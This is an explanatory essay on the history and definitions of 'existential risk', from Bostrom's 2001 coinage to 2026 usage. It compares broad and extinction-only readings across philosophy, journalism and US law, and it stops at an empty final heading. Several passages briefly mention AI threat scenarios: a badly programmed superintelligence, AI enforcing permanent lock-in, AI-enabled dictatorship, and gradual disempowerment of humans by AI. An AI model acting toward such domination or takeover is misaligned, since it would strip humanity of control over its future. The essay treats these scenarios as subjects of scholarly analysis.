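# "Existential risk": what the term means and how it came to be read as "extinction"

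## Where the term came from and the terms close to it

An existential risk is, roughly, a danger to the whole future of humanity. Philosophers, disaster researchers, journalists and a few lawmakers use the term, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Many mean the risk that humans die out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term in this field in 2001, used it for both extinction and outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose most of what they or their descendants could have achieved.

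"Existential catastrophe" can be read broadly, as the loss of humanity's long-term potential by extinction or otherwise, or narrowly, as extinction alone. Suppose a dictatorship takes over the world without killing anybody, and its surveillance makes revolt impossible forever. This would be terrible on either reading, but an existential catastrophe only on the broad one. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the regime and still disagree about whether the term applies.

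A smaller confusion concerns the word "risk". Strictly, an existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on such risks, found writers using the term for both the chance and the catastrophe itself. One paper on pandemics, for example, gave each pandemic a one in ten thousand chance "of causing an existential risk", which literally means a chance of a chance.

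### The coinage

Bostrom, then at Yale, presented the idea in April 2001 at a Palo Alto gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology. Two notices followed. On 12 May, Bostrom (2001) announced a written version, *Existential Risks*, to the Extropians, a mailing list for people who hoped that technology would transform human life. This announcement is the earliest dated text found so far that uses the term. The other notice, Bostrom's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, is an undated item on the Foresight Institute's website. In it, he wrote of "what I call" existential risks and described them as "ways in which humankind could go extinct or have its potential permanently destroyed".

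Both notices already include extinction and ruined potential in the term's meaning, so the broad reading is the original one. However, the headline on the Foresight item mentions only extinction, as does the first part of the paper's subtitle, "Analyzing Human Extinction Scenarios and Related Hazards".

The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published Bostrom's paper on 1 March 2002. A few days earlier, Brian Atkins (2002), of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had recommended it in an online discussion of how the world might end, as "one of the more definitive works in this area". Bostrom thanks Atkins in the paper's acknowledgments. *Existential Risk*, a web page from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford institute that Bostrom later directed, describes the 2002 paper as introducing the concept. Human extinction was an older subject, and Bostrom cites with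 praise a 1996 book on it by the philosopher John Leslie. Bostrom's contribution was to group extinction with permanent failures that leave survivors.

The adjective "existential" is older still. Grammarphobia's *An existential question* (2015), a column on English usage, follows the Oxford English Dictionary in dating it to 1693, when it appeared in a translation of Latin papers by Thomas Barlow, a bishop of Lincoln, and meant "having to do with existence". Taken literally, an existential threat is a threat to something's existence, although Grammarphobia also found news reports of "existential struggles" in shipping and parenting. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of existential risk*, the phrase "existential threat" began to spread during the Cold War and took off in the 1990s and early 2000s, when Bostrom was writing.

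No text from before 2001 with the exact phrase "existential risk" has surfaced. This is weak evidence that none exists, because theologians and existentialist philosophers wrote a good deal about risk and may have used the phrase. The theologian Paul Tillich came close when he wrote, in the second volume of his *Systematic Theology* (1957), "The risk of faith is existential". He meant that a person who puts faith in the wrong thing can lose the meaning of their life, which has nothing to do with the fate of the species.

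Wiktionary's entry for *existential risk* lists a general sense, a risk that could destroy or permanently damage any entity, with examples about Boeing and Tesla. It also lists a "human extinction" sense, with the coinage attributed to Bostrom in 2002. Bostrom did coin a sense of the term, but his covered more than extinction.

In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory* (2021), the literary scholars Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods complain that they found nobody in the field discussing what "existential" means. They would like the field to take up the existentialist tradition, with its attention to how particular people live with danger and mortality. Their complaint is fair as applied to the 2002 paper, where Bostrom introduces the term without saying why he chose it. The omission probably matters, because a reader who knows the adjective but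 hasn't seen the definition will guess "threat to existence" and so take the term to mean extinction.

### The 2002 grid and definition

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, started from risks in general and sorted them in two ways. Scope is the size of the group at risk, and it has three levels: personal, local and global. Intensity is how badly the risk would affect each member of the group, and it has two. People can recover from an endurable harm, or at least find ways of coping with it. A terminal harm either annihilates its targets or cripples them irreversibly, so that they can no longer live anything like the life they aspire to. Three levels of scope and two of intensity make six cells, and Bostrom put an example in five of them:

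| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Personal | Your car is stolen | Death |

The X marks existential risks, the ones that are both global and terminal.

The broad reading is already present in the word "terminal". Bostrom's terminal harms to a single person include a life sentence and permanent severe brain injury as well as death, and his terminal harms to a group include permanent enslavement. Applied to all of humankind, the same idea includes a species that is alive but has lost its prospects, so the X stands for more than extinction. The two columns differ in whether recovery is possible. Bostrom placed a "Nazi-style Reich" that lasts a decade among the endurable global risks, horrible as it would be, because humanity could eventually recover. He also did not count a limited nuclear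 exchange between India and Pakistan as an existential risk, though it could well be terminal for the cities under attack.

Bostrom's formal definition has the same two parts. It covers any risk whose "adverse outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life", which is the extinction half, "or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition does not mention *Homo sapiens*, so if humans gave way to intelligent descendants of some other kind, the first half would not apply, even though the human species would be gone. Bostrom reworded the definition in the 2010s and the philosopher Toby Ord shortened it in 2020, but neither limited it to extinction.

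Bostrom's third dimension is probability, by which he meant the best estimate people can make with the knowledge they have at the time. Something can therefore count as an existential risk even if it later turns out never to have been dangerous. His example is the first atomic test, in 1945. Some people involved had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still calls the test the first man-made existential risk because nobody could be sure at the time.

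### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom then divided existential risks into four classes. He took the names partly from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper" and partly from the title of a book on general relativity. Three of the classes depend on the idea of posthumanity, by which he meant a society of people greatly enhanced by technology, with longer lives and stronger minds.

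A bang is the sudden extinction of intelligent life, by accident or on purpose. The scenario Bostrom ranked as most probable now looks dated. In it, somebody deliberately releases microscopic robots that copy themselves and eat up the biosphere. He also listed nuclear war, engineered viruses and a badly programmed superintelligence.

In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into posthumanity. For example, civilization might collapse after using up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals, leaving the survivors unable to rebuild. A crunch can also happen without a disaster. One of Bostrom's examples is "technological arrest", in which reaching a posthuman world proves too hard.

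Shrieks are cases in which some form of posthumanity arrives, but only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. For example, a stable, intolerant world government might allow only a small part of the good that a posthuman world could contain. Bostrom acknowledged that the word "desirable" makes the class hard to apply, a problem critics have since emphasized. The dictatorship from the beginning of this section would be a crunch if it permanently halted technological progress, or a shriek if it presided over a posthuman world and stunted it.

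In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises but then drifts slowly and irrevocably until the things we value have disappeared or nearly so. Bostrom's main scenario is an evolutionary one in which beings who spend some of their resources on play, or on anything else that doesn't help them compete, are gradually replaced by beings who don't. Whimpers also include a drawn-out conquest by hostile aliens, so they too can end in extinction. But only a bang is extinction as most people picture it, a sudden disaster that leaves nobody alive.

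Bostrom thought a crunch much less likely than a bang and advised readers not to let crunches dominate their thinking, but he gave shrieks a "substantial probability". He thought it would be misguided to put the overall chance of existential disaster below 25 percent. That figure covers all four classes, so it is a mistake to quote it as a 25 percent chance of extinction.

From this he drew a rule of thumb that people who want to act for the good of humankind as a whole should maximize the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He called the rule maxipok. What it recommends depends on how "existential risk" is read. On the broad reading, working to prevent a permanent tyranny serves maxipok as directly as working to prevent a plague that kills everyone. On the narrow reading, it serves the rule only if the tyranny would make extinction more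 likely.

### "X-risk" and "XR"

The short form, "x-risk", came some years later. The earliest citation in Word Spy's *x-risk*, an entry in an online dictionary of new words, is the headline *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (8 September 2007), from a think tank called the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Bostrom says "existential risk" throughout the talk, which he gave at a conference in 2006, so the abbreviation seems to be the headline writer's. The earliest citation in Wiktionary's *x-risk* is a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong. Some writers drop the hyphen, and the Future of Humanity Institute has used "xrisk". The sound of "existential" is enough to explain the abbreviation, and no source connects it to the X in Bostrom's grid.

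The dictionary Word Spy also gives the abbreviation "x-risk" the narrow reading, defining it as a danger that could lead to human extinction.

The origin of "XR" is less well documented, and no first use has come to light. It is also the short form a general audience is most likely to misunderstand, because most people who recognize the letters take them to mean Extinction Rebellion, the climate protest movement, or extended reality, the umbrella term for virtual and augmented reality.

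### Global catastrophic risk

A global catastrophic risk, or GCR, is a risk of serious damage to people all over the world, whether or not they could recover from it. The standard source is *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a book that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. They used the term loosely for risks that might do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". A disaster that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would qualify, even if some region escaped unharmed, but one that killed 10,000 people or cost $10 billion, such as a major earthquake, would not. They left the range between those figures vague and saw no need for a cut-off. Seth Baum (2009), reviewing the book for the journal *Risk Analysis*, defined a GCR by roughly the higher figures. Either way, the threshold is far below extinction, since 10 million deaths would be about one in 800 people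 alive today.

In his 2006 talk, Bostrom treated existential risks as a subset of global catastrophic risks (GCRs). By then he had added two levels to his grid: "imperceptible", an intensity below endurable, and "transgenerational", a scope above global for harms that reach all later generations. The loss of one species of beetle is transgenerational and imperceptible. Aging, his example of a global and terminal risk, may kill everyone now alive, but a later generation could still solve it. He moved existential risks to the corner box, for risks that are both transgenerational and terminal. The four boxes at that corner, including that one, made up the GCRs. The Future of Humanity Institute also calls GCRs a superset of existential risks.

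Treating existential catastrophes as a subset of global catastrophes works for most cases. A world war from which civilization recovers is a global catastrophe but not an existential one, and extinction in a pandemic is both. The classification is harder to apply when nothing visibly goes wrong. If technological progress stopped for good at about the present level, and people lived in reasonable comfort for as long as the Earth supported them, Bostrom would count this as an existential catastrophe, a "crunch". Yet it would kill nobody and damage no property, so by the 2008 illustrations it would hardly be a global catastrophe. Counting well-being that never comes about as "damage" would preserve the subset relation, but deaths and dollars would then be of little use as a measure. It seems better to say that the two categories overlap heavily and that neither quite contains the other.

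Mixing up these terms can lead people to compare estimates of different events. In the same talk, Bostrom cited 30 percent over 500 years from Leslie, 50 percent over a century from the astronomer Martin Rees, and his own 25 percent to show that everyone who had studied the matter thought the risk high. These estimates differ in the events they cover as well as in their time spans. The Future of Humanity Institute later cautioned that Rees's "fifty-fifty" was about whether our present civilization survives the century, and that it could fall without extinction or an existential catastrophe. Bostrom did say in the talk that all the figures were subjective and more or less grabbed from a hat, but the agreement between them is weaker than even that suggests, because they don't all estimate the same thing.

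### S-risk

The last neighboring term is "s-risk", short for "suffering risk", which means a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor set out the idea in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), and Max Daniel brought it to a wider audience with a talk in 2017. In Daniel's original wording, the suffering had to vastly exceed all suffering that has existed on Earth so far. In a later version of the text, it has to be significant relative to expected future suffering. The change matters if the future is very large, because suffering that vastly exceeds all past suffering could still be a small part of what is to come.

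A footnote to Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) allows for a "hellish" degree of severity, which leaves room for something like s-risks. Daniel took the idea further and classed s-risks among existential risks in the talk "S-risks: Why they are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them".

Other writers treat existential risks and s-risks as overlapping sets, and examples support this view. If every human being died painlessly tonight, that would be an existential catastrophe without astronomical suffering. A permanent tyranny that kept billions of people in slavery, generation after generation, would involve both. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on s-risks, has described a harder case, in which the universe is one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. The suffering is astronomical, but whether any potential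 has been lost depends on whether such a universe could count as humanity doing as well as it can. Somebody who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering may say that it could. Somebody who gives preventing suffering priority over nearly everything else will say that it could not, and may count any future that fails to get rid of almost all suffering as an existential catastrophe.

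## The case for defining it as lost potential

People who read "existential risk" broadly tend to start from why extinction would be so bad. The deaths of everyone alive would be terrible, but Bostrom, Ord and like-minded philosophers think the greater loss would be humanity's future, perhaps millions of years of it. A permanent worldwide tyranny could ruin nearly as much of that future without killing anyone. If the lost future is the main reason to fear extinction, it is also a reason to fear such a tyranny, so these philosophers want one term for both.

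### Bostrom's revision and Ord's shorter version

Bostrom's most-cited definition comes from the 2013 paper that also mentions "hellish" outcomes. It rewords both halves of his 2002 version. The first half is now the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life", where the earlier version referred only to annihilation. The second is now the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development", where the earlier version referred only to "potential".

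The definition includes "premature" because humanity and its descendants will die out eventually, at the latest when the universe runs out of usable energy, and an end that late would not be a catastrophe. It includes "desirable" because humanity has the potential to do both good and terrible things, and permanently losing the ability to torture would not be a tragedy. Adding "desirable" also puts a judgment about what is good into the definition.

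Bostrom also replaced the bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers with four plainer classes. Their definitions depend on "technological maturity", meaning productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.

| Class in 2013 | What happens | Nearest class in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Bang |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Crunch |
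| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a badly and irreparably flawed form | Shriek |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, and later events ruin them for good | Whimper |

The new scheme no longer mentions posthumanity, so it is a little easier to accept for readers who have no wish to become posthuman.

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) shortened all this to one line: "An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's longterm potential." The definition doesn't need to mention extinction separately, since an extinct species has no potential left. Ord explains losing potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", and sorts the catastrophes by what the lock-in leaves behind. Extinction leaves a world without humans, and unrecoverable collapse leaves a world without civilization. In an unrecoverable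 dystopia, civilization is intact but stuck in a terrible form. Bostrom's 2013 scheme also counts a permanent halt to technology as a catastrophe, even if life stays comfortable. That case fits awkwardly into Ord's categories, because civilization survives and people wouldn't normally call a pleasant world a dystopia.

Ord uses "humanity" to mean more than *Homo sapiens*. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he explains that he singles out humans because they are the only beings known to respond to "moral reasons and moral argument". If humans give rise to new kinds of moral agents, the word should include them. Bostrom's definition covers such descendants too.

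Bostrom's and Ord's wordings give different results if humans die out and another intelligent species later evolves on Earth. Bostrom's "Earth-originating intelligent life", taken literally, would include the new species. Convergence Analysis therefore prefers humanity "or its descendants". It accepts the odd consequence that an existential catastrophe might not be so bad, since other intelligent life could make good use of the part of the universe that humans left empty.

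### A regime with no way out, and one with a slight chance

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) gives an example of what an extinction-only definition misses. In Example A, a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth, uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, and leaves nobody any chance of escape. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming becomes impossible for decades and no humans survive.

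If only extinction counts, the existential catastrophe is the eruption. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the worst of the damage came much earlier, when the regime took hold, because after that something was bound to wipe out humanity eventually. Bostrom's definition counts the takeover as the catastrophe. This seems right as a guide to action, because someone who could stop only one of the two should stop the takeover, since stopping the eruption would only prolong the regime. But a person could accept that and still want a different word for the takeover. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend saying "extinction risk" wherever it will do, because everyone understands it and "existential risk" is jargon.

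Their Example B is the same except that humanity has a slight chance of escaping the regime someday. Bostrom's definition doesn't clearly settle whether this takeover is an existential catastrophe. If it isn't, the term leaves out an event that people have the same reasons to avoid. If it is and humanity later escapes, a "permanent" loss has turned out to be temporary.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord attribute the problem to treating potential as something that humanity either has or lacks. They propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". The expected value of the future is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. "Value" here means whatever people care about and want in the world. Under this definition, the takeover in Example B counts as a catastrophe from the start, whatever happens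 later. If the hope of escape then disappears, that is a second existential catastrophe, because most of the little expected value that remained is lost.

An escape would have the opposite effect. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that greatly raises expected value an "existential eucatastrophe", after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale, and the chance of such an event an "existential hope". The origin of life on Earth was probably an existential eucatastrophe. They admit that Bostrom's definition already covers such events in a way, since it compares humanity with the best it could reach, so missing a eucatastrophe counts as a catastrophe. But they find it more natural to talk about events than non-events. If life never arises on a suitable planet, for example, it would be strange to call billions of uneventful years a catastrophe.

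### Greaves's formula

The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves made the proposal more exact. According to Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

The symbols have these meanings:

- V is the value of a possible course of history.
- p is the set of probabilities that the available evidence supports before C is taken into account.
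- E[V, p] is the expected value of the future on those probabilities.
- p_C is the same set of probabilities, adjusted on the supposition that C happens.
- X is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity, and p_X is the set adjusted for that.
- α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

The left side is the expected value that C takes away. The bracket on the right is the expected value that immediate extinction would take away, which Greaves treats as the value of humanity's future. So an event qualifies if it is nearly as bad as extinction, or worse.

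Suppose a free future is worth 100, extinction and permanent dictatorship are both worth 0, and the chance of a free future is 60%. The expected value is then 60. Immediate extinction would reduce it to 0, so to qualify, an event must reduce the expected value by more than 54 if α is 90%, or by more than 30 if α is 50%. Now suppose a dictatorship takes over, with a 1% chance that its subjects will overthrow it and go on to a free future. The expected value falls from 60 to 1, a loss of 59, or about 98%. The takeover therefore qualifies on either choice of α, even though the best possible future is still worth 100.

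The choice of α matters more in milder cases. A war that cut the chance of a free future from 60% to 25% would remove about 58% of that chance, enough to qualify if α is 50% but not if it is 90%. Greaves doesn't mind leaving α vague, because the concept itself is vague in the same way.

A harder question is how to adjust the probabilities for C. One method is to update on C as if we had just learned that it happened. In Greaves's "Secret lock-in" case, a dictatorship uses advanced AI to make itself permanent, but only its inner circle knows. Everyone else keeps hoping until they discover the truth. Because the discovery is terrible news, it would itself be an existential catastrophe under this method, even though it makes nothing worse. Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, which changes the probabilities only to reflect what C would bring about. Under that method, the lock-in is the catastrophe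 and the discovery is only evidence of it.

Because the probabilities depend on evidence, they also depend on the date. If a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everyone has known about it since, the probabilities of 2023 already include it, and supposing that it happened does not change them. Relative to 2023, the dictatorship seems not to be a catastrophe. Greaves suggests judging the event by the evidence people had before it occurred. Another answer she offers is to use objective chances instead of evidence, since the real chance of recovery can collapse without anybody noticing. She leans toward evidence because it is unclear which science's chances would be the right ones.

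The formula also assumes that extinction would be enormously bad, as Greaves acknowledges. Someone who expects the future to contain far more misery than happiness may think that immediate extinction would raise expected value. The right side of the formula is then negative, so even an event that changes nothing counts as an existential catastrophe. Such a person may still regard a global tyranny as one, but would need to measure it against something other than extinction.

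### Whether "potential" adds anything

Greaves thinks that "potential", properly understood, amounts to expected value. She reaches this view by considering other meanings. One, which Ord considers in a note, is the value of the best future that remains possible. In this sense the invented dictatorship destroys no potential, since the best possible future was worth 100 both before and after the takeover. Even extinction might destroy none, because a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity. Counting only realistic possibilities leads back to expected value, because "realistic" means "probable enough".

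Ord's note also considers defining potential as the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course. Greaves objects that people worry about permanent dictatorships because they don't expect humanity to follow that course. Her objection depends on whose behavior counts. If only the subjects' behavior counts, even their best efforts may be hopeless, in which case a dictator's takeover does destroy potential. But Ord describes potential as what humanity can achieve "through the combined actions of each and every human". That includes the dictators, whose best course would be to resign, so on this meaning the takeover would destroy very little potential.

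With those two meanings ruled out, Greaves is left with expected value at the actual odds. She admits that the argument isn't conclusive, but it is a good one. It explains why the takeover with a 1% chance of escape feels like a loss of potential even though nothing has become strictly impossible.

The two ideas still differ over permanence, which Bostrom includes in his definition and Ord intends in his. Greaves tests the permanence condition with a case she concedes is unrealistic. A powerful sadist in the 21st century creates an astronomical number of people, more than are expected to live from 2200 onward, and tortures them all their lives. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. With enough victims, expected value falls by as much as it would in extinction, so this is an existential catastrophe under the formula. Yet humanity's prospects after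 2200 are as good as ever, and few people would say humanity had lost its long-term potential.

The case shows that an event can be as bad as extinction without doing permanent damage. Greaves therefore treats a requirement of permanence as optional. It directs attention to the cases that worry people in practice, in which things stay bad for the rest of the future, but it makes the definition more complicated and less widely applicable. People concerned with s-risks have reason to leave it out. Those who keep it need to word it carefully, because requiring that the loss actually last forever would bring back the puzzle of Example B.

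### Futures between catastrophe and success

The worked example allowed only two outcomes, worth 0 and 100, but real futures could fall anywhere between those values or below zero. In a 2013 reply to the philosopher Nick Beckstead, Bostrom conceded that "existential risk" is a less useful concept if plausible futures vary continuously from bad to good. But he thought that extinction, at least, was fairly clear-cut, and that many good-enough civilizations might approach the best course over time.

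The philosopher William MacAskill, who shares Bostrom's concern for the long-term future, doubts this. In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, he argues that humanity, if it survives, will probably achieve only a small fraction of what it could. Suppose humanity has a 75% chance of surviving, and that its future would then be worth 20 out of a possible 100. The expected value is 15. Making survival certain would raise it to 20, whereas making the future as good as possible, at the same chance of survival, would raise it to 75.

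One of the essays models the value of a future as the product of many factors, each between zero and one. A civilization that got ten things 80% right would then achieve only about 11% of the possible value. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, an online reply, points out that this product can never be negative, although some futures could be worse than nothing.

This pessimism makes the choice between meanings of "potential" more important. If potential means the best possible future, then achieving only a tenth of it looks like an existential catastrophe, even if nothing in particular went wrong. Greaves's formula avoids this result because it measures loss from what people can expect now, and that expectation already allows for humanity falling well short of the best.

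In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) raise the same doubt about maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. In their example, new bioweapons create a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk but lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, and make all future civilization 5% less valuable. A 5% loss is much too small to be an existential catastrophe, so the government is the better choice under maxipok.

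To see why they think this is a mistake, split the effect of an action into two parts:

(P_x − P_b) K_b + P_x (K_x − K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript x stands for taking the action and b for a baseline of doing nothing useful. If the future without the government is worth 100, the first part is a gain of 1 (0.01 × 100) from greater safety, and the second is a loss of 5 from a worse future. The government therefore does harm overall, but maxipok does not reflect this because it includes only the first part.

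Maxipok would still be a good guide if nearly all futures were either close to worthless or close to some very high value, an assumption that MacAskill and Assadi call "Dichotomy". They consider three arguments for it:

- Any decent civilization may drift toward the best form of society. They reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or take care never to learn it.
- Value may have an upper limit that is easy to approach, so that most surviving societies end up near it. But badness seems to have no such limit, since a hell ten times as large is plausibly ten times as bad. Even a tiny chance of an enormous hell could then outweigh all the good that survival might bring, and the view would favor extinction.
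- The best use of resources may be a thousand times better than almost any other, so that anything less is close to worthless. They are agnostic about this.

MacAskill and Assadi argue that even if the last of these claims is true, different groups may divide up the resources of space. If groups that use resources in the best way control a third of them, the future has roughly a third of its possible value, and a slightly larger share would make it slightly better. They add that people who are unsure whether futures fall into two clusters should give some probability to futures between them.

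Maxipok might also be right if the effects of everything short of an existential catastrophe faded over time. MacAskill and Assadi answer that AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying themselves and checking the copies against backups. They think this kind of lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction. They therefore want altruists to work on "grand challenges", where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

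Several readers replied to *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version that MacAskill and Assadi posted on an online forum. One pointed out that Bostrom offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb, so cases where it fails don't refute it unless some other rule does better. The same reader proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most harmful lock-ins would leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been. Those lock-ins would themselves be existential catastrophes, so following maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them. This seems the best reply, but it depends on a guess about how bad lock-ins usually are, for which nobody has good evidence.

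Another reader thought that division might make the future harder to influence. With a vast number of independent groups, the good and bad ones would average out, and the most important thing would be to survive until the division. A further reply was that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in. This supports maxipok over grand challenges, but it also counts against the broad reading of "existential risk", because governments that agree about what extinction is may disagree about which permanent regimes would be dystopias.

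## The case for reading it as extinction, and how that reading spread

One reason to keep "existential risk" for extinction alone is that people can more easily agree on what the term covers. Another is that many already use it that way. This narrow reading was common, and Congress had put it into law, before warnings about AI and extinction filled the news in 2023.

### Before 2023

The subtitle of Bostrom's 2002 paper had already put extinction first. In his 2013 paper revising the definition, he remarked that most discussion had dealt only with extinction. By then the broad definition had existed for over a decade but had done little to change what people discussed.

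Newspapers also used the phrase. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched the news database Nexis on 8 June 2023 for articles containing "existential risk" along with "AI" or "artificial intelligence". She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, with a marked rise from about 2017. A search limited to UK newspapers found about 200, the earliest from 2007. Her search missed articles that applied the phrase only to asteroids or pandemics, so these counts don't measure how often the news used it overall.

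A count of articles also can't show what the writers meant, and Nerlich's examples use the term in different senses. In November 2017 *The Telegraph* reported Bostrom's view that a superintelligent machine could lead to "the extinction of mankind". That July, *The Independent* had quoted Elon Musk calling AI a "fundamental existential risk for civilisation", and a civilization can fall without the species dying out. In January 2022 Andy Martin wrote in *The Independent* that "existential" used to be about personal angst and was now about the fate of the planet, adding, "We've gone from nervous breakdown to social collapse." So British readers had seen at least two meanings before 2023, extinction and the collapse of civilization. Neither is quite Bostrom's, because he counts a collapse only if recovery is never possible.

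The clearest early case of the narrow reading is the U.S. Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law on 23 December 2022 as part of a defense bill. Its definitions are now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code. Congress defined existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", without mentioning the loss of humanity's potential. It defined global catastrophic risk separately, as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide.

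Little in the law depends on the narrower term, "existential risk". Congress also ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risk. A third definition, of "global catastrophic and existential threats", requires only the failure of critical infrastructure or significant harm to civilization. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would not be an existential risk under this statute, but it would plausibly be a global catastrophic risk, so officials could still study it.

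RAND, an American research organization, carried out the assessment. In the preface to *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) follow Congress and equate existential risk with human extinction. Their chapter on definitions lists the statute alongside Bostrom, Ord and a paper from the United Nations disaster office, which counts "the irreversible end of development" as well as extinction. They then point out that extinction is itself unclear. Some researchers take it to mean that nobody is left, while others draw the line at fewer than 5,000 people. People could also disagree about whether humanity would survive if everyone lost their free will to some manipulative force, or uploaded their minds to computers.

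To allow for these complications, Willis and colleagues interpret existential risk as involving more than deaths, including well-being and the stability of institutions. They also treat the collapse of civilization as a possible route either to extinction or to a permanent loss of human potential. They started from an extinction-only definition and ended up fairly close to Bostrom's. Their stated reason is a little odd, since doubts about whether an uploaded mind is human don't show that stable institutions belong under the term. A more likely reason is that Congress had asked mainly about global catastrophes, for which they needed wider measures anyway.

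### The statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, including Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The statement, given in full in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and does not use the word "existential".

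Some reporters kept the statement's word, "extinction". *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), from the German broadcaster DW, came out the same day and used it in both headline and text. Others switched to "existential". In *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, Vincent reported for Australia's ABC that the signatories feared "a potential existential threat to humanity". A week later, the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) described the statement as a warning of a "potentially existential threat" and then quoted the sentence about extinction. Neither outlet explained the change, presumably because the two words seemed to mean the same thing.

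People close to the field did the same. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post announcing the sentence on the forum LessWrong, expressed hope that it would make "AI x-risk" a more acceptable topic of public debate.

Describing an extinction risk as "existential" is accurate, because extinction is an existential catastrophe on both readings. The reverse substitution is an error, as when a headline presents a researcher's estimate of existential risk as the risk of everyone dying. The coverage of May 2023 was therefore accurate enough, but it probably encouraged readers to treat the words as synonyms and make the reverse substitution themselves.

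The Center for AI Safety was worried about more than extinction. Nerlich reproduces a BBC summary of the dangers the center listed at the time, which include regimes that "enforce narrow values through pervasive surveillance and oppressive censorship" and humanity becoming dependent on machines. Bostrom could count either as existential if it were permanent and bad enough, but the center's one-sentence statement covers them only if they end in extinction. The title of the statement's page has changed to match this narrower scope, from *Statement on AI Risk* in a copy from June 2024 to *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* by November 2026.

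### How people use the term now

In September 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic warned publicly that AI might kill everyone, and the subject returned to the front pages. The American broadcaster NPR covered the warnings in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026). The headline uses the phrase "existential threat", and the accompanying summary refers to "fears of AI wiping out humanity".

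The mathematician Timothy Gowers is more explicit in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He introduces "x-risk" as the usual name for the risk that AI could "kill us all", and says he will use it only for extinction by AI. His definition is narrower than the statute's, which covers extinction from any cause. He also says he will use "the probability of x-risk" to mean the probability of extinction, which avoids the old confusion between the chance of extinction and extinction itself.

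Focusing specifically on extinction lets Gowers calculate the expected number of lives saved by reducing the risk. He estimates that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, that number would be over eight million, or 0.1% of everyone alive. Nobody could do the same calculation for existential risk in the broad sense, because a permanent tyranny might kill no one.

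Other writers allow for outcomes besides extinction. Benthall (2026) took the title of *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* from a phrase of the AI researcher Samuel Marks. He found the phrase grimly funny and asks what is similarly bad to human extinction. Later in the post he finds a candidate in Hinton's remark on the BBC that anyone who wants to know what it is like not to be the apex intelligence should "go ask a chicken". Chickens are dominated by humans but are in no danger of dying out. Benthall observes that an AI dominating humanity would put something different at stake from an AI killing everyone, and that this is where the "similarly bad outcomes" come in.

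Researchers also still use the broad reading in their own papers. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*, whose subtitle refers to "Systemic Existential Risks". They argue that AI could replace people step by step in the economy, culture and government, until humans permanently lost their influence over how society runs. They count that loss as an existential catastrophe.

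### Reasons to prefer the narrow reading

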